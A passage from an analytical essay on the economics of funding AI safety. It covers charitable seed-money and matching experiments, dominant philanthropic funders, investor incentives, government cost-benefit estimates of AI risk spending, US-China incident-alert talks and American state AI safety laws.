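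Only part of this money goes to making AI models safer. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than \$130 million in grants across four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. The foundation's model safety category includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

### Seed money and matching

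Charities often announce a large gift before asking the public for more. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested this practice in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, using letters that asked 3,000 households to help buy computers for a university research centre. Increasing the seed money from 10 to 67 per cent of the target raised donations nearly sixfold. Promising to refund donors if the campaign failed raised donations by about 20 per cent.

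Seed money helps with a threshold good because it can remove the equilibrium in which nobody pays. If a philanthropist covered two of the three payments that the five developers' safeguard needs, a single developer would net 20 by making the third. But the gift also crowds out developers' own payments. In the equilibrium where each developer pays at random with the same probability, that probability is 24 per cent, and the safeguard works 75 per cent of the time. Without the gift, it works 72 per cent of the time in the better equilibrium of this kind. The average number of developers paying falls from 3.1 to 1.2, so most of the philanthropist's money replaces theirs. The gift achieves far more if the developers would otherwise have paid nothing.

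Seed money may also persuade people by showing that somebody else thought the project worth funding. The results from the letters could not separate the effect of this signal from the effect of being closer to the target.

Under a matching offer, an extra gift depends on whether the donor gives. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment that sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American nonprofit. Offering to match donations raised the amount given per letter by 19 per cent, but offering two or three dollars for every dollar donated raised it no more than offering one. Similarly, the investors in Heeb and colleagues' experiment would not pay significantly more for ten times the impact.

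Rondeau and List (2008) compared unconditional and matching gifts in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, using letters for an environmental charity. Announcing an unconditional gift increased donations, but offering a match did not. This is some evidence against the idea that donors mainly want to be pivotal, because only the match depends on what they give. Some donors may have suspected that the charity would get the matching money anyway. Professional grantmakers can check this more easily than someone reading a letter, so they may respond more to a genuine match.

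### Choosing among several projects

Donors can also fail by spreading their money over too many projects. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi found in 2015 that groups coordinated less well when they chose among several equally good threshold projects, and that the problem was smaller when one project was clearly better.

*Pro-Rich and Progressive*, by Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which some donors had more to give than others. It put 240 people into groups of four for 12 rounds. Each group had 220 tokens per round and a project needed 132, so a group could fund only one. Contributions to a project that fell short were lost. In some groups, members had different numbers of tokens, from 34 to 76. In some groups, each member also had a different favourite project, which paid that member a bonus of 39 points and the others 27.

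| Differences between members | Rounds in which the group funded a project |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Favourite projects | 34.4% |
| Number of tokens | 53.9% |
| Both | 56.7% |

When members differed in both ways, 96 per cent of the successful projects were the richest member's favourite. The three poorer members gave the most to that project from the first round, before they could see what the richest member would do. Together they gave it an average of 42 tokens, compared with 23 for the next most popular project. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the richest member's favourite served as a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it.

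The richest member paid for this influence. Among the groups with both differences, in those that succeeded most often, a member with ten more tokens gave about nine more. Most groups also kept funding the project they funded first. Of the 60 groups in the experiment, 49 funded the same project every time they succeeded, two switched projects, and nine never funded any.

### Giving alongside a dominant funder

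The experiment suggests that when a safety project needs several funders, smaller donors will back the projects the dominant funder chooses, so early grants could shape the field for years. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, is one example of joint funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over \$30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. It does not show who committed first, or whether the work would have gone ahead if any one of them had declined.

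The richest member in the experiment had 76 tokens and could not fund a project alone, but Coefficient can pay for most AI safety projects by itself. If Coefficient would fund a project anyway, a smaller donor's gift only frees some of Coefficient's money. The smaller donor is more likely to be pivotal where Coefficient cannot or will not give.

Coefficient Giving offers similar advice, saying that some conservative policy groups fall outside what Good Ventures will fund and that groups working on European policy benefit from having European donors. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* adds political campaigns, which foundations cannot fund, and research that Coefficient had judged not good enough. The only donor willing to fund a rejected project is pivotal, but funding it may not do good, because that donor may be the only one who has misjudged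 the project.

Many of Coefficient's grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source, which can create an implicit match. If a grantee accepts up to half of its budget from Good Ventures, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures add another. If the limit is a third, each outside dollar lets it add 50 cents. Not all of the matching money is a net gain, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else.

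For these and other reasons, Coefficient said in 2025 that it could usually recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This is Coefficient's own estimate, but a dominant funder that wanted to keep the field to itself would be unlikely to say it. Coefficient also admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, and says it is glad that a smaller fund was already making grants there. A second funder can therefore contribute separate judgement as well as money.

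New donors do not always bring independent judgement. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided more than \$200 million of the roughly \$1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. If these donors follow Coefficient's recommendations closely, they help pay for its choices without correcting its mistakes.

Small early grants may be more decisive than large later ones. EA Funds says a first grant of \$25,000 often determines whether a pilot project goes ahead, and that many institutions do not make grants that small. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that received \$143,000 in initial funding in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's \$160 million grant. Manifund was raising money when it chose this example, and another donor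 might have funded Timaeus instead.

Additional money may also matter less than it used to. In 2025 Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce AI risk "profoundly underfunded", but by 2026 it said that staff time was the main limit on its impact and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. An experienced person who can start or assess a project may now be harder to replace than another million dollars. Coefficient is funding new organisations partly so that they will be ready for future donors.

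### Investors in AI companies

Investors expect to get their money back, so they pay for safety only if they accept a lower return for its sake. Buying existing shares gives the company no money, and if one investor refuses them, someone else can buy them. Even then, participants in the stock auction paid extra for ethical shares, but their stakes were tiny. Buying new shares does finance the company, although a popular company can usually find other investors.

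Investors who own shares in several rivals have a selfish reason to want cooperation. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of every developer in the version of the five-developer example where each payer loses business worth 15. If three pay, the investor's share of the cost is 3 and its share of the benefit is 15. The lost business doesn't affect the investor, because it goes to companies the investor also owns. The investor therefore gains 12 from an arrangement that the developers could not sustain by themselves. An investor in only one developer has the same reason to defect as that developer.

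There is little evidence that outside investors have knowingly given up returns for AI safety. The nearest case is OpenAI's 2019 structure, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left the rest to the nonprofit. A cap that high costs investors nothing unless the company is extraordinarily successful. Later investors wanted fewer restrictions. In 2025 SoftBank disclosed that its planned investment of up to \$40 billion in OpenAI could fall to \$20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October and removed the cap.

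Some investors pay for safety, but as philanthropists. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. These investments may have increased their later giving, but the money also helped build one of the companies whose risks they now pay to reduce.

The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. At the end of 2025, its existing shares in OpenAI were worth about \$140 billion. A safety measure that reduced the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the foundation \$1.4 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months of 2026. But its control of OpenAI might let it reduce risk in ways that no grant could.

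Much of the expected growth in philanthropy depends on the same companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about \$40 billion a year to American giving for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that this ties independent scrutiny of AI to the value of the companies under scrutiny. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A fall in AI share prices could reduce the money for such work, even if the fall came from a slowdown that safety researchers had recommended.

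## What governments pay for AI safety

Governments can pay for AI safety out of taxes, and they have reason to count the benefit to all their citizens. A government could therefore sensibly spend an amount that would ruin a company or use up a foundation's money.

### The price of a 1 per cent risk

American agencies judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost by valuing a statistical life at about \$10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of dying, and from the extra wages they accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay \$1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death.

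*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of \$10 million, or \$100,000 per person. That is more than America's annual GDP per person of about \$85,000, but the benefit is a better chance of living for several more decades. Spread over 20 years, it comes to \$5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For the United States, that would be more than \$1.5 trillion a year.

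This first estimate assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones's full model is less optimistic:

δ(*x*) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e⁻ᵏˣ)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, *x* is the share of GDP spent on safety each year, and *k* measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. Spending should rise until the risk reduction from another dollar is worth as much to people as a dollar of ordinary consumption.

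In the main scenario, the risk is 1 per cent, it arrives after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

The table, calculated from Jones's equations, shows the best annual spending as a share of GDP for different levels of risk and effectiveness of spending. The column headings give the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

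| Risk without spending | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 0 | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 8.0% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 16.3% |

The best level of spending is either zero or very large. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety, and if it does, the value of the lives at stake justifies spending far more. At the two higher risk levels, the best amount falls when spending becomes very effective, because less money is then enough.

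Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose and don't show how likely each case is. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than \$310 billion a year.

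### Objections to the estimate

The most uncertain number is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has experience of what a year's GDP could achieve in AI safety. In a simpler calculation, Jones assumes that 1 per cent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level. The economist Danial Lashkari put two question marks beside that assumption in his slides for *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. The model's smooth curve may also be inaccurate for small amounts of spending, since a few cheap projects could be excellent value even in cases where the recommended spending in the table is zero.

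The risk estimates are also open to dispute. Jones cites Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, then uses a much lower figure, 1 per cent. Lashkari lists framing and overconfidence among the biases that could distort such surveys, and quotes critics who think the Grace survey approached the subject from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. But a government that dislikes unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible probability, which would raise spending.

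Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Lashkari objects that the deaths from Covid and the cost of preventing them were much clearer than they are for AI. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. Lashkari also compares AI with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

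The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks much smaller than 1 per cent, and people would run out of money if they paid for large reductions in risk at the same rate as small ones. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each dollar given up is a greater loss as spending rises. Without that allowance, the best level of spending in the main scenario would be about 21 per cent.

Lashkari's most important point for policy is that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. A slowdown would cost little public money but would delay AI's benefits, including any lives AI would save. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced deaths from other causes.

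### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would stop enormous numbers of future people from living. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think this argument could justify more than voters would accept, such as extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They argue that governments should instead use the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to roads and pollution.

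Shulman and Thornley propose a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than \$400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would reduce by at least 0.1 percentage points the chance of a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At \$7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth \$1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to \$646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are alive now.

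The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining all the ways the world might be, given present evidence, and suggesting that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on preventing pandemics and only up to \$10 billion on AI over the decade. On their assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Jones's minimum of 1 per cent of GDP is about 300 times as much per year. The gap is so large because Jones asks how much would be worth spending if more money kept reducing the risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of particular measures. A government could accept their smaller figure without settling most of the disputes about Jones's model.

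### A country's chance of being pivotal

Some measures are too expensive for one country but worthwhile for several. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a \$1 trillion project that would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They cautiously estimate that it would be worth \$646 billion to the United States, so the country should pay only if others shared the cost.

If the project might also fail for lack of partners, each country has to multiply its benefit by its chance of being pivotal. Suppose a joint programme would cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, but works only if both the United States and China take part. At Jones's values, the cut is worth \$10,000 to each American, or about 12 per cent of a year's GDP. Suppose also that other countries value it at the same share of their own GDP, and that American, Chinese and British GDP are about \$31 trillion, \$20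 trillion and \$4 trillion. Using the same share for each country is an assumption about what states would pay and does not mean that lives in richer countries matter more.

| Country | Value of the cut in risk | Assumed chance of being pivotal | Most it should pay | Global benefit needed per dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | \$3.7 trillion | 30% | \$1.1 trillion | \$4 |
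| China | \$2.4 trillion | 30% | \$720 billion | \$6 |
| Britain | \$480 billion | 1% | \$4.8 billion | \$30 |

The United States' chance of being pivotal equals the chance that China takes part, and vice versa. Britain is pivotal only if both take part and the programme needs something only Britain can add. Britain's low chance of being pivotal reduces what it should pay far more than its smaller economy does.

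The last column applies to research that helps a little regardless of how much other countries spend. Pivotality matters less here, but governments again have a reason to free ride. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, so on these assumptions the United States receives about a quarter of the benefit. A selfish American government would fund research that produced at least \$4 of global benefit per dollar spent, while a British one would require about \$30.

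A country's chance of being pivotal depends on more than its size. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Taiwan could therefore be decisive for a pause, although its economy is smaller than Britain's. Goldstein also thinks a global pause could not be achieved without China, and doubts China would join.

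The United States might not need China's cooperation for every safety measure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the current risk depends only on the more capable developer, so American restraint would lower that risk for as long as American companies stayed ahead.

### What governments have budgeted

Public spending on AI safety began far below any of these estimates. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. For 2024, Congress set aside up to \$10 million for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Shulman and Thornley also mention \$20 million in AI safety research grants from America's National Science Foundation. Together, these sums are less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

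Low perceived pivotality alone can hardly explain such small sums. If Britain valued the joint programme in the table at \$480 billion, it would have had to put its chance of being pivotal below about one in 4,000 to justify paying only £100 million. The same calculation for the \$10 million American budget gives about one in 370,000. More likely, the governments thought the risk was lower, doubted that money would reduce it, or never made this kind of calculation.

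The pattern also differs from the alliance model, in which the largest member pays more than its share. Relative to GDP, Britain's initial funding was about 100 times America's, or about 20 times if Britain spread it over five years. Britain may have wanted influence over the companies and over other governments' policies, which would be a private benefit. The comparison also leaves out testing by American defence and intelligence agencies.

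Budgets are an incomplete measure of what governments do for AI safety, because regulators can also make companies spend money on it. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, so a modest public budget could lead to much larger private spending on safety.

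Other policies change companies' incentives. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They find that merging competitors, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments, or having a cautious public developer enter the race can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Jones suggests taxing AI chips, which could raise money for safety research.

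### Whether states wait for one another

Research on climate policy gives some idea of whether voters want their country to wait for others to act. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to support economic sanctions against countries that pollute heavily, or to shame them publicly, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty. In *How robust is public support for unilateral climate policy?*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2015) found fairly robust support for acting alone.

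Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) go further in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, arguing that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty to prevent free riding. In their view, the main obstacle is conflict within each country between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose. They acknowledge that this theory and the free-riding theory often predict the same behaviour.

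Evidence that states do not wait for one another is weaker evidence against free riding than it seems. When a public good has no threshold, a selfish country does too little whatever others do, so it has no reason to wait for them. The decision rule predicts waiting only when a country's contribution is useless unless others contribute too, as in a joint slowdown of AI. Cutting emissions does some good even if no other country joins, so the climate results may not apply to a slowdown.

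Polls suggest that Americans would accept some delay for AI safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI's development. The question did not vary what China would do, so the result does not show whether support depends on China's actions. Researchers could test this directly by telling some randomly chosen people that China had accepted a limit and others that it had refused, then comparing their support for an American limit.

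Domestic conflict over AI is easy to find. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than \$100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had spent \$28.4 million and was reporting no new donations, while pro-regulation groups were raising millions. Brockman withdrew a planned \$25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

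This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's account, since the two sides were fighting over who would bear the costs of American rules. But foreign competition is also part of the domestic argument, because companies that would lose from regulation can warn that China will overtake them. A politician who repeats this warning may believe it or may simply be siding with the companies.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

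The delegations were badly matched at the first official talks between the United States and China on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Progress was faster in 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

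A channel like this is a weakest-link good with two members, so neither can free ride. It also costs very little and slows neither country's companies. The decision rule predicts that the two countries will agree, but so does almost any other theory, because both benefit and neither gives up much.

Using the channel will be harder than creating it. A government that reports an incident may have to admit that one of its country's models has failed, and the report could reveal what the model can do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies on each side, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel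 rather than a process".

Some of that work has to happen within each country, because a country that cannot detect its own incidents has none to report through the channel. According to Hashim and Irwin, the US government's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first meeting in October and assigned one official to set up incident reporting.

The two governments have been less willing to accept limits that could affect the race. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's position doesn't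 necessarily show that China is more willing to pay for safety, since a country that is behind has more to gain from a rule that slows the leader.

In Shenzhen the two leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said competition between the countries would not affect this agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

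The two countries therefore cooperated where it left the race unchanged and competed harder elsewhere. Fear of falling behind explains this better than doubt about being pivotal. With only two leading states, neither can plausibly think its participation in a joint limit is unimportant, but each might still doubt the other would comply. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

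### American states that acted first

Three American states have passed AI safety laws without waiting for Congress or for other countries. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from 2028.

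Domestic politics explains this sequence better than simple free riding does. Once California had made developers publish their frameworks, people in New York and Illinois could read them too. Their legislatures could have relied on California's law, but both passed their own. Hashim and Irwin report that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation, so a state politician can gain support by voting for a law even if it adds little to what other states have done. This support is a private benefit, which the decision rule includes in *w*.

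California's lawmakers also had good reason to think their law would matter. Several leading developers are based there, and few could afford to leave such a large market. A company that writes a safety framework for California will probably use it elsewhere too, which gives the state more influence over AI than many countries have.

But the laws are weak evidence of how much the states would sacrifice for AI safety. Most of the cost falls on a few very large companies, and the leading ones had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. It would be stronger evidence if a state acted alone to adopt a measure that could drive away those companies and their taxes, such as a limit on training more capable models.
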